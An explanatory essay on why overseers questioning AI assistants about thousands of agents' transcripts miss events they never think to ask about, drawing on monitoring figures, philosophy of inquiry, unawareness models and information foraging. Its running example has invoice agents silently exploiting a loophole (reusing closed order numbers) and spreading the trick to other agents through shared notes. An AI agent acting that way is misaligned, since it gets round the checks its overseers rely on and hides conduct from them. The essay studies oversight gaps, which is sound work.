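# Can Overseers of Large AI Agent Systems Ask the Right Questions? The Unknown-Unknowns Problem in Querying AI Assistants

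## The task of questioning an AI assistant about thousands of agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human input. Some companies now run thousands of agents at once. Nobody can read everything that so many agents do, so a common proposal is to have another AI model, an assistant, read it and answer people's questions in ordinary language. The proposal assumes that people will ask about the things that matter, but a person who has no idea that something has happened is unlikely to ask about it. The assistant can then answer every question truthfully without mentioning the most important event. This is the unknown-unknowns problem in overseeing agents.

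### Agents, agent systems and transcripts

Researchers define "agent" in several competing ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents, combines elements of existing definitions rather than choosing one. It uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a person in the loop, and does not imply that the software has a will of its own. As an everyday example, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people ask an agent to find every appetizer with tuna on a recipe website and save the names and addresses in an alphabetical file. The agent worked in the browser one action at a time, and the person could step in to correct it.

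In an agent system, many agents run together. One agent may split a job into parts, assign them to other agents and collect the results. Agents may also message one another or leave notes in shared files. The overseer is the person responsible for what the system does.

Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. According to *Transect* (AISI, 2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a final test score reveals little about which approaches an agent tried or where it got stuck, and reconstructing this from a long transcript can take a lot of time and expertise. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, reports that transcripts can run to hundreds of pages. One test analysed in the paper, in which several agents did AI research together, generated almost 13 million tokens (words or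 pieces of words), which would be roughly ten million words of ordinary English prose.

### The scale in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its main internal platform (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*; CNA, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Together they made more than a billion decisions that month. A person working nonstop would need more than thirty years to review them at one second each, so automatic monitors do this work instead. One screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 cases a week to people. These monitors apply criteria set in advance, so an overseer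 who wants to know anything else has to look for it or ask.

In October Anthropic followed with a study of its own workforce. By August, agents directed by employees worked about six times as many hours as the employees did, and 19 times as many in research organisations, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Even non-technical staff would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

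Most organisations have far fewer agents than this. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports figures from Nudge Security, which tracks its customers' use of AI tools. Among customers with any agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. These counts are not quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Nudge Security counted agents present in an organisation and Anthropic counted agents at work at one moment. Still, the gap is wide enough that overseeing thousands of agents is probably, for now, a problem for AI developers and a few heavy users.

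### How an overseer questions the assistant

Several companies already sell assistants that read such records. Splunk, which makes software for analysing machine data, describes how its assistant works in the manual for its agent-monitoring product. The user opens a chat panel beside the records and types a question, such as why an agent took a certain action. The assistant queries the stored records and can examine one bad result or patterns across many sessions. It answers in the panel, with links to the records it used so that the user can check them. The user can ask follow-up questions in the same thread, which keeps the context of earlier answers. Splunk saves each thread, but a new thread carries over nothing from earlier ones. Splunk says it wants product managers and business owners to be able to investigate agents without learning to use the interface for raw records.

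Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI models, describes training "Oversight Foundation Models" to be superhuman at answering questions about other models' behaviour (*Incident Investigations*). Its *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) says developers want to know, for example, how an agent's strategies change during training, why it performs worse inside a new version of the software around it, and whether it is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

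Some sellers promise that even a poorly aimed question will work. Bulatova and Allam (2026), in *Introducing Ask Trigger to your dashboard*, write that the assistant of Trigger.dev, a service for running automated tasks, can answer any question across all of a customer's runs. They say that asking "how's prod?", meaning how the live system is doing, triggers a full health check. Sentry's *Seer Agent*, a product page from a company that tracks software errors, invites users to describe whatever seems off and promises "issues you didn't know were related". Sentry's assistant covers software applications in general. Both sources are advertising, so they are evidence only of what the sellers claim.

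### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a fact that a person knows they lack. An unknown unknown is a fact that a person lacks without realizing it, so they don't think to ask about it.

A supermarket chain uses 3,000 agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. Some agents prepare the invoices and others pay them. Ruth, the overseer, can question an assistant that reads the agents' transcripts. Every invoice must carry a purchase order number, but some arrive without one. One preparing agent finds that the payment software accepts the numbers of orders closed years ago. It fills in an old number, the payment goes through, and the agent writes the method into a notes file that the other preparing agents read. Within a week, hundreds of them are doing the same, without any failed payments or alarms.

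Ruth knows that agents sometimes pay an invoice twice, but she does not know how often it happened last week. That number is a known unknown, so she can ask for it. The use of closed orders is an unknown unknown to her, because she does not know that the software accepts them and has never considered that agents might share such a trick. The engineer who built the payment software knows about the loophole, so whether any agent has found it is a known unknown for him.

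Things that did not happen are easy to miss in the same way. In the recipe task, half of the ten completed attempts ended in a wrong result, and in most of those the agent had never scrolled down to the appetizer section of the site. A list of the agent's steps has no entry for a step it did not take. Pilditch and colleagues found a larger omission when they put all their research agents' work on one timeline. The agents had spent their effort on operational work and on writing the manuscript, with little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses.

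### Questions that miss the fact

Ruth can fail to learn about the closed orders even if the assistant never makes a mistake. In the simplest case, she asks only about double payments, late payments and total spending, gets correct answers, and has no reason to keep asking.

The assistant may also answer her question from the wrong records. Suppose an auditor mentions missing order numbers, and Ruth asks whether agents have paid any invoice without one. The assistant has access only to the transcripts of the paying agents, where every invoice has a number because a preparing agent filled it in earlier. It replies truthfully that it found no such payment. This mistake is easy to make with real records. Agents often work through the account of the employee who set them up, and Help Net Security reported a warning from Nudge Security that a company's logs then "show the employee, not the agent".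 A search of those logs for agents' actions will miss them. In a smaller example from the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the agent's log that three items had gone into a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser showed two.

Or Ruth may ask in terms that do not fit what happened. She asks whether any agent has forged an order number. The assistant finds no forgery, because every number belongs to a real order and the transcripts describe the step as matching an invoice to an existing order.

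Ruth does not receive a false statement in any of these cases. She would receive one if she asked exactly the right question, whether agents have used closed orders, and the assistant answered no although the transcripts show that they have. Assistants do make such errors. Transluce cautions that coding agents that analyse records may parse the data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick out convenient examples, and Splunk tells users to follow the links and confirm what matters. Checking the evidence can expose a false answer, but it doesn't help Ruth when she has asked about forgery, because the evidence supports the answer she got. The two problems, false answers and unasked questions, overlap in places. A good assistant might mention the old numbers to someone who asks about forgery. A false answer can also prevent a question. If the assistant wrongly assures Ruth that nothing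 unusual happened last week, she has less reason to ask about order numbers.

This affects whether people keep control of the work they delegate. Agents do depart from what people intend. CNA reported that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September 2026, and developers searched their agents' records after security incidents that year. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a user must "find and define the problem" before correcting an agent. Their participants had far easier conditions than Ruth, with a handful of tasks and a readable account of each, but still missed errors. In the last of their three studies, a redesigned display helped twelve participants find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy (by 0.18 standard deviations). It also made them markedly more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error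 (by 0.85 standard deviations). The sample was small, and participants were checking answers rather than thinking up questions, but higher confidence with little gain in accuracy is still worrying for anyone who signs off on agents' work.

### Whether follow-up questions reach what the first one missed

On the hopeful view, a poor first question does little harm, because asking takes little effort and the overseer learns from each answer what to ask next. Ruth asks about double payments. The answer cites a dozen invoices, and she opens one and notices an order number from years ago. She asks why it is there, and two questions later she has the full explanation. She did not need to think of closed orders at the start, because one answer happened to involve them.

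*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) describes an investigation that began with a mistaken assumption. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's staff reran the test, found a gap of 11.4 points, and used their tool Docent to look for the reason. In under an hour, Docent identified time limits as the probable cause. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of runs, against 29% for GPT-5 Codex, and the test's instructions never mentioned a limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher. The staff's question had assumed that GPT-5.1 Codex was worse at the tasks, so a badly framed question can sometimes still lead to the right answer. This is the toolmaker's own account of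 one success. Sentry's *Introducing Seer Agent* gives a similar account of a weekend outage, in which a manager who did not work on the code daily described the errors he was seeing. Within seconds, the assistant traced them to rate limits on one model in certain regions. Sentry estimates that this would have taken him at least half an hour by hand.

The doubtful view is that follow-up questions stay close to the first one. The assistant selects records relevant to the user's question and answers from them, and the user bases the next question on that answer. If none of the invoices that were paid twice has a closed order number, Ruth can ask about double payments all afternoon without learning about the closed orders. Both success stories began with a visible symptom, a lower score in one and an alert about 5,806 errors within an hour in the other, but the closed orders produce no symptom.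 Sentry describes its typical user as someone who already has one: "you know something about the symptom. You just don't know where to look."

Other sellers' advice and products give the doubters some support. Splunk urges users to "be specific about the symptom", and recommends asking why one named check failed in 12 sessions rather than "what's wrong with my agent?" It has a separate tool, Signals, that reports issues users "didn't know to look for" without waiting for a question. Fullstory, which records visits to websites, warns in *The Trust Gap in Agentic Analytics (and How We're Closing It)* that problems "nobody thought to look for stay invisible" until revenue falls. It also sells both agents that watch continuously and agents that answer on demand. In Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026), an engineer makes a similar point about automated checks. The engineer had built a conference-schedule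 assistant that invented speakers. A simple check against the list of speakers would have caught this, but people write that check only after they have read a transcript and seen the failure.

The two views disagree most directly about vague questions. If Ruth could ask "What happened last week that I would want to know?" and hear about the closed orders, she would not need any idea of what she was missing. Trigger.dev presents this sort of question as a good one, while Splunk presents a similar question as a poor one. To answer it well, the assistant would have to find a practice in the transcripts of 3,000 agents that set off no alarm and looks like a routine match in each transcript. A health check of the usual measures of errors and delays would probably find them all normal. Whether vague questions help therefore depends largely on how often an answer contains something the question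 did not ask for, and on whether the reader notices it.

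## Whether one can ask about something one is unaware of

### Meno's paradox

Plato described a version of Ruth's difficulty in the *Meno*, probably written around 385 BCE (*Plato: Meno*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Socrates admits that he does not know what virtue is and suggests that he and Meno look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, which unknown thing he will aim at, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma in which nobody can search for what they already know, because they have no need to, or for what they don't know, because a person "does not know what to look for" (translation used by Haslanger in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*).

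Socrates' answer is that the soul learned everything before birth, so inquiry is remembering. Two other replies don't depend on a theory of the soul. The first is that if knowledge comes in degrees, a person can use the part they know to look for the rest. A note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* points out that the Greek phrase for not knowing is very strong, "absolutely nothing at all", and hints at the question of whether knowing is all or nothing. The second reply separates knowledge from true belief, a distinction that Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, considers the key to Plato's solution. Someone who doesn't know what virtue is may still have true beliefs about it that are good enough to guide a search.

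Both replies work for Ruth's question about double payments, because she knows what a double payment is and lacks only the number. She has no beliefs about the reuse of closed orders, but she could still learn about it by asking, "What tips did the agents write down for each other last week?" A question can pick out a fact by a general description, so the asker needs to have thought only of a category that contains the fact. If it has never occurred to Ruth that agents leave notes for one another, she lacks that category too.

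In his essay collection *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992), the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger describes a related situation, the b-predicament, in which a person can ask a question that has a right answer but could not think of that answer themselves. Suppose Ruth notices that payments no longer fail for lack of an order number, and asks why. Every explanation she can imagine is wrong, but she can still ask, and she would understand the answer. This is encouraging because it shows that people can ask for answers they could not think of. But they need a starting point, in this case the change Ruth noticed.

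### What a question takes for granted

The question "Why did the agents miss the deadline?" assumes that they missed it, which philosophers call a presupposition. Every direct answer has the form "They missed the deadline because...", so if the agents finished on time, no direct answer is true. The helpful reply is "They didn't miss it", which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a corrective answer.

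Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, argues that people should not inquire into a question unless they know that it has a true answer. On this view, a good inquirer knows that there is an answer without knowing what it is. Part of his evidence is that it sounds odd to say "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is it?" He also asks the reader to imagine someone who has no idea which of the four inner planets is largest and wonders whether it is Earth or Mars. The largest is Earth, so the question has a true answer. But Willard-Kyle says the person should not have asked it, because for all they knew the largest was Mercury or Venus.

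An overseer can leave out possibilities in the same way. Ruth might ask whether slow software or a shortage of agents caused a delay, when the agents were in fact waiting for replies from one another. A question about a fixed list is even riskier. If she asks which of agents A, B and C missed the deadline, and only agent D missed it, the true and complete answer is "none", which may well reassure her.

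The obvious objection to Willard-Kyle's norm is that people often learn from badly founded questions. He accepts this, and quotes Khalifa and Millson's remark that questions with false presuppositions can be "engines of good inquiry" because the corrections are informative. He replies that people also learn from mistakes but still try to avoid them. For overseers, whether a false assumption gets corrected matters more than whether the question broke the norm. The Terminal-Bench investigation began with a false assumption about a model's ability and ended well because the staff used the records to correct it. An assistant that looked only for causes of a missed deadline would give Ruth no such correction.

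But Willard-Kyle's norm doesn't explain why Ruth fails to ask about closed orders. The question "Did any agent reuse a closed order?" has a true answer whether or not one did, so anyone who can formulate it easily meets the norm. Ruth lacks something more basic. Willard-Kyle cites the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that curious people must at least be able to conceive of everything their questions are about, and Ruth has never thought of agents and closed orders together.

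### A formal theory of unawareness

Economists became interested in unawareness because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could happen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes a person who hires a builder and never imagines that city rules might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the rules, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know about them.

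The usual model of knowledge begins with a set Ω of states, each of which describes one way the world might be. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which the agents finish late. In each state, a person considers some states possible, and she knows E if E holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows E. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬K(E) is the set in which she doesn't know E. Dekel and colleagues add U(E), the set of states in which she is unaware of E, and impose three conditions on it:

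- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows, of a specific event E, that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The usual model also assumes necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "the agents either exchanged messages or didn't". Together, these assumptions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything. Suppose Ruth is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E). By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E), so U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)). By KU introspection, she never knows U(E), so ¬K(U(E)) = Ω. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), meaning that whenever Ruth is unaware of E, she fails to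 know something that is true in every state. Necessitation rules that out, so U(E) must be empty.

Weakening necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues replace it with the assumption that a person who is aware of E at least knows trivial truths about it, such as "E implies E". They prove that, even under this weaker assumption, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

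They trace the problem to the states, because each state is both the economist's complete description of the world and a possibility that the person considers. If the description records whether agents message each other, then a person who reasons about the states already has messaging in mind. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the problem to necessitation instead. He argues that an unaware person violates it anyway, so it can't count against the usual model, and he proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. Both sides accept that people are unaware of things, but they disagree about how to represent this.

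Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, repair the model by using several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Suppose Ruth keeps track of cost and delay but has never thought about whether agents message each other. Her set has four states, one for each combination of high or low cost and late or on-time work. A richer set has eight, because each state also records whether the agents exchange messages. Removing that detail from any of the eight gives one of Ruth's four. The real situation may be one of the eight, while Ruth considers only her four. In her states, "the agents exchange messages" is neither true nor false, because their vocabulary cannot express it.

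This changes the meaning of "not", so that ¬E covers only the states where E is false and the vocabulary can express E. With this change, Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness as not knowing E and not knowing that one doesn't know it, U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). They prove that all three of Dekel and colleagues' conditions hold, and that a person can be unaware of some things while knowing others.

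In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, a person is aware that something may be true exactly when she is aware that it may be false. They conclude that one can be aware of questions, such as "Is it raining?", as well as single events. So Ruth, who is unaware of messaging, can't ask whether agents message each other. This follows from the definition of unawareness, so it isn't a finding about people. The model adds a consistent way to reason about several people who are unaware of different things. In one example, the owner of a firm has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of an innovation that would raise the firm's value, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The model can also describe an engineer who knows about closed orders and knows that Ruth has never thought of them.

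### Asking what one has not thought of

KU introspection rules out only knowing that one is unaware of a specific thing. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that a person knows there is something they are unaware of, without knowing what. Most people have been surprised often enough to believe this about themselves, so they can sensibly ask, "What have I not asked about?"

People can normally say what would count as an answer to their question, even if the list is long. Ruth cannot list any specific answers to hers, because listing one would make her aware of it. Her general suspicion is also hard to express in the basic model of Heifetz and colleagues, because a statement of the form "I am unaware of either this or that" needs a vocabulary that contains both, and she has neither. A logician would have to add the word "something" to cover matters that Ruth cannot name.

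Ruth can be sure the question has a true answer, since nobody has thought of everything, so it passes Willard-Kyle's test. But it has far too many true answers. For example, she has never considered how many commas the transcripts contain, and she doesn't need to. It would be more useful to ask what she hasn't thought of that would change her decisions. To answer that, the assistant must know the records, know what matters to Ruth, and have some idea of what she has already considered. With an open question, then, the assistant rather than the overseer has to think of the right topic.

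Meno's worry about recognising what one is looking for also has a partial answer. When the assistant mentions closed orders, Ruth can tell at once that she hadn't thought of them. But she can't tell whether the answer is complete, so she could repeat the question forever and still not know when to stop. Experiments are needed to find out how the wording of an open question affects what people learn.

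### Why silence is informative only to someone who expects an answer

Sometimes a listener doesn't need to ask, because they can infer the answer from the other party's silence. The economists Grossman and Milgrom showed this in 1981 for an informed party who may keep quiet but cannot lie. Suppose an outside contractor runs Ruth's agents, and she decides how many invoices a day they may pay without a human check. The contractor wants the number as high as possible. Ruth would allow 3,000 if payments have been on time, 2,000 if they have been two days late and 1,000 if five days late. She thinks the three cases are equally likely. The contractor knows which is true and can prove it.

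If Ruth treated silence as no information, she would allow the average, 2,000. A contractor whose payments are on time would then speak up and get 3,000. Ruth can work this out, so she would take silence to mean either two or five days late, and allow 1,500. A contractor who is two days late would then do better by saying so and getting 2,000. That leaves only five days late as the meaning of silence, so Ruth allows 1,000. Economists call this process unravelling. Ruth learns the whole truth without asking, because the contractor wants to look good and she is suspicious of silence.

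Suppose next that Ruth would halve the number if agents exchange messages that nobody checks. If she has thought of this, a contractor whose agents don't do this would again say so, and Ruth would take silence as an admission. A contractor with punctual payments and agents that exchange unchecked messages would end up with 1,500.

If messaging has never crossed her mind, the contractor proves that payments are on time, says nothing else, and gets 3,000. Ruth has been as suspicious as anyone could be about delay and cost, but she can't be suspicious about messaging because she doesn't notice that the contractor said nothing about it. Sherlock Holmes could draw a conclusion from the dog that did not bark because he knew it would have barked at an intruder. Dekel and colleagues use the same story, but in their version Watson learns nothing from the dog's silence.

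A contractor whose agents don't exchange messages has no reason to bring up the subject either, since Ruth already treats the system as if they didn't. But if two contractors are competing for the job, the one whose agents don't exchange messages could gain by telling Ruth to ask the other about it.

*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) tested the idea with a game between buyers and sellers. The seller knows a product's quality and whether it has an extra feature. In theory, a seller tells an unaware buyer about the feature when it makes the product more attractive and keeps quiet when it would reduce sales. Participants played 15 rounds about quality alone. In the 16th, the experimenters introduced the feature, either to both players or only to the seller. Full information came out less often when the buyer had not heard of the feature, as the theory predicts, but the difference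 was only marginally significant in this preliminary draft.

Unravelling is also unreliable when people know exactly what the other side might be hiding. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), described in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders took advantage by withholding bad news. So real overseers will probably be less sceptical than the theory assumes, even about cost and delay.

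An open question, such as whether there is anything else she should know, would help Ruth only a little. The unravelling argument requires her to rank the possible facts from best to worst and assume the worst, and she can't rank facts that she can't name. The contractor can mention something true but minor, and Ruth can't tell whether a more important fact is missing. If the contractor refuses to answer, she has reason to worry but still doesn't know what to look into.

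An AI assistant may have no motive to hide things, so an open question may be more useful when Ruth puts it to the assistant. But the assistant's silence is no easier to interpret. If it answers only what she asks, and she doesn't ask about messaging, it will leave messaging out whether the agents exchange ten messages or ten thousand.

### Delegation when some options are out of sight

Ruth also has to decide what others may do on her behalf, and someone better informed can benefit by choosing which options she hears about. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study someone who must choose in advance which actions to permit. The person who will act knows more about the circumstances and tends to prefer higher actions, such as more expensive products. The person in charge can permit only actions she is aware of.

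Suppose the contractor can set up the agents in many ways, from 0 (a human approves every step) to 100 (the agents work entirely alone). Each week, circumstances determine which setting he prefers, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Ruth always prefers a setting 20 points lower, but only the contractor sees the circumstances. If she knew of every setting, her best rule would be to allow anything up to 60, because in the weeks when he wants more than 60, he wants 80 on average and she wants 60.

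The contractor does better if Ruth does not know about the settings around 60. Under Auster and Pavoni's formula, he tells her about everything except the settings between roughly 43 and 77. Ruth must then either stop at 43 or also permit 77. Both are equally far from 60, and in the model she settles ties in the contractor's favour, so she permits 77, which she would have forbidden if she had known about 60. Auster and Pavoni measure each side's loss by the squared distance from its preferred setting. The contractor's average loss falls by about two thirds and Ruth's rises by about a quarter, even though everything he told her was true. If Ruth had known about the setting 60 from the start, he would have gained nothing by hiding the others.

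This trick works only on someone who is unaware, not on someone who is merely uncertain. If Ruth could describe every setting and doubted only whether some were available, she could write "anything up to" a chosen limit, and a gap in the contractor's list would not force her to accept 77.

She might instead list the forbidden settings. Auster and Pavoni point out that the contractor would then have no reason to tell her about settings she left out, because he could use them. The agents were in a similar position when they reused closed orders, since nobody had thought to prohibit that.

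An overseer who knows that she is unaware of some options can keep her question open by adding a clause that lets the contractor propose new settings later. Auster and Pavoni identify conditions under which the clause always benefits her, provided the contractor reveals the same options at the start as he would without it. But the clause also gives him a reason to hold back some options at the start and propose them in weeks when they suit him. When he proposes a setting, Ruth can infer that he gains from it. She can't learn anything from the proposals he doesn't make, because she doesn't know what they would have been.

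Whether an informed party raises a new subject depends largely on how doing so makes them look. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs. If she is unaware that some suppliers have lower costs, no supplier tells her, because the other suppliers would look worse by comparison. Suppliers may tell her about higher-cost suppliers, who make them look better, but even this disclosure can fail when there are more than three types of supplier.

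Some evidence from real markets fits these results. For a related paper, Auster and Pavoni collected reports from about 1,400 Italian retail investors. The less knowledgeable investors reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. These are self-reports, and advisers may have had other reasons to offer short menus, so the pattern doesn't prove that advisers hid the products between the extremes.

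### What the models assume about people

In these models, a person either has a possibility in mind or does not. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor of fifty years earlier who had never thought of a disease like AIDS. Overseers are often in between. Ruth may know that software can exchange messages but not think of it on Monday morning, though a colleague's remark or a line on a checklist would remind her. The models can describe her state that morning, but they don't predict which things slip her mind or what would bring them back.

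These models also make learning very easy. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the person in charge fully understands an option as soon as she hears of it. A real overseer who reads the sentence "agents share notes on order matching" may learn a new fact without seeing why it matters. The informed party in these models also knows exactly what the listener is unaware of. An assistant that reads thousands of transcripts has to guess, and may repeat what Ruth knows or leave out what she doesn't.

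Dekel and colleagues propose their three conditions as requirements for any good model of unawareness, and they don't claim to describe how people think. The theory can show that an overseer who is fully suspicious, asks flawless questions about cost and delay, and receives only true answers may still never hear about the messages. How often this happens to real people and which subjects they tend to miss depend on how they search and what they notice.

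## How models of search predict what an overseer will miss

### Searching as foraging

Ruth can question an assistant about 3,000 agents, but she has to choose which subjects to ask about and when to switch to another. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) explains such choices with a theory biologists developed for animals looking for food. Food comes in patches, such as berry bushes, and an animal loses time travelling between them. Information also comes in patches, such as a website, a folder, one agent's transcripts or a topic like double payments.

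Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a Canadian defence report about intelligence analysts, gives the basic formula:

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value of the information a searcher gains, T_between is the time spent finding and reaching patches, and T_within is the time spent reading inside them. R is the rate of gain, which the theory assumes searchers try to maximize.

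Most patches yield less the longer a searcher stays, because the best items come first and later items repeat them. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out when to leave. Suppose all patches are alike, reaching each one takes s minutes, and t minutes inside yield g(t). Then R = g(t) / (s + t). This rate peaks where its derivative is zero, which gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (s + t).

The left side is the patch's yield per minute at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average yield per minute over the whole trip, including travel. A searcher should leave as soon as the patch's yield per minute falls below that average. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem. *MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026), an interactive demonstration, treats the average as the opportunity cost of staying, because the searcher could be getting that yield elsewhere. When travel takes less time, the average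 rises and the searcher should leave earlier.

### What cheap questions do to depth and breadth

Suppose before Ruth had an assistant, starting on a new topic took her 40 minutes, because she had to find the right records and work out how to read them. Each topic holds six useful facts. After t minutes on a topic she has found 6t / (t + 10) of them, so she finds the first three in ten minutes and the rest more and more slowly. Charnov's rule gives the best time to spend on a topic as √(10s) minutes, where s is the number of minutes it takes to start one. For Ruth that is 20 minutes, so she learns four facts about each topic and gets through eight topics in an eight-hour day.

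The assistant cuts the time it takes to start a topic to two and a half minutes, so Ruth should now spend only five minutes on each topic. She covers 64 topics instead of 8 and learns two facts about each instead of four. By the end of the day, she knows four times as many facts as she would have without the assistant. But if an old order number would have been the third fact she learned about double payments, she now misses it, unless one of her 56 extra topics leads her to it.

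An assistant also makes reading faster. If Ruth can find half of a topic's facts in two and a half minutes instead of ten, she should spend even less time on it but learn more before she leaves.

| | Minutes to start a topic | Minutes to find half its facts | Best minutes per topic | Facts learned per topic | Topics per day | Facts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 10 | 20 | 4 of 6 | 8 | 32 |
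| Faster switching | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 of 6 | 64 | 128 |
| Faster switching and reading | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 of 6 | 96 | 288 |

If a is the time needed to find half the facts on a topic and s is the time needed to switch topics, the share of a topic that Ruth should learn is 1 / (1 + √(a/s)), which depends only on the ratio of the two times. If an assistant sped up switching and reading by the same factor, she would go just as deep and cover more topics. The theory predicts shallower questioning only if switching speeds up more than reading does. That is probably the usual case with AI assistants, since a new question takes seconds to type, while checking the evidence behind an answer still means opening the records and reading them.

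The 64 topics are also an assumption. Charnov's rule assumes there is always another patch to go to, but Ruth can only ask about topics that occur to her. If she can think of only eight, she should divide the day among them and spend nearly an hour on each. She then learns about five facts per topic, or 41 in all, a modest improvement on 32 but far short of 128. Quick switching mostly benefits people who have many different things to ask.

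Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, caution that such models describe the best possible strategy, which people may not follow exactly. Experiments suggest people come fairly close. Bryant describes work by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which participants dividing their time between tasks behaved as if they had allotted a certain time to a task and added a fixed amount with each success. An overseer with this habit will stay with a topic if the first few answers are interesting and drop it if they are dull.

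Skim readers similarly move on when a section yields too little. Bryant points out that this works only if the beginning of a section indicates how useful the rest is. In a transcript, the one line about a closed order may come near the end.

### Information scent

Readers use cues, known as information scent, to guess what lies behind a link, a title or a line of summary. Card, Pirolli and colleagues recorded eight sessions of people using the Web and found that scent strongly affected the path they took. According to Bryant, people who did the same kind of task also tended to leave a website just after the average scent of its links had dropped.

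Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, computed scent from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. For each word i in the searcher's goal, he added up the contributions of the cue words j on the screen:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

B_i reflects how common the goal word is in general, and W_j is the weight of the cue word. S_ji is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of finding word j near word i to the probability of finding it elsewhere. A higher total means a stronger scent.

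Suppose Ruth is looking for duplicate payments. The word "refund" appears in 4% of passages that contain "duplicate" and in 0.2% of other passages. The ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3, so a summary that mentions a refund has a strong scent. Next she looks for forged order numbers, and the summary of a preparing agent's work reads "matched invoice to existing order". If "matched" appears in 5% of passages about forgery and in 10% of others, the ratio is one half and its logarithm is −0.7. The word lowers the scent, so the formula predicts that she will be less likely to open the record she needs.

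Pirolli tested three ways of measuring scent in Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted 742,833 documents into clusters and described each cluster in a few lines. Eight participants used it to look for documents on set topics, and Pirolli examined 151 of their cluster choices. All three measures predicted the choices much better than chance. The simplest counted the words a cluster's description shared with the topic. But 56% of clusters shared no words with the topic, and choices among the clusters this measure ranked low looked more random.

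Modern assistants match meanings as well as words, so Ruth does not need to guess the exact words in the transcripts. This helps if an agent wrote "cleared the same bill again" where she would write "double payment". It helps much less with the closed orders, because the agents described them as routine and a faithful summary will repeat that.

Scent can also mislead, and errors add up when a search takes many steps. Bryant reproduces a hypothetical calculation by Pirolli of how many pages a searcher opens before reaching the right one. When cues mislead the searcher up to 10% of the time, the number hardly depends on how many links away the page is, but above 10% it rises steeply with distance. Ruth would have to go from an answer to an invoice, then to the transcript of the agent that prepared it, and then to the shared notes, so she would need reliable cues at every step.

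### Why an optimal searcher passes over an event without cues

Foraging theory also covers which kinds of item are worth opening. The rule is to rank the kinds by their average value per minute of reading, start with the best, and add the next kind only if it yields at least as much per minute as the searcher already gets without it. Pirolli and Card conclude that if low-value items such as junk mail aren't worth reading, the searcher should ignore all of them, no matter how many arrive.

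Bryant retells Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10. Reading any email takes a minute, and one junk email in 100 saves her $10, so reading junk is worth an average of 10 cents a minute. When she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, orders alone bring in about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the junk as well. When she gets one order an hour, they bring in about 16 cents a minute, so she should stop reading junk. She will then miss every offer that would have saved her $10, because she can't tell those emails from other junk without opening them.

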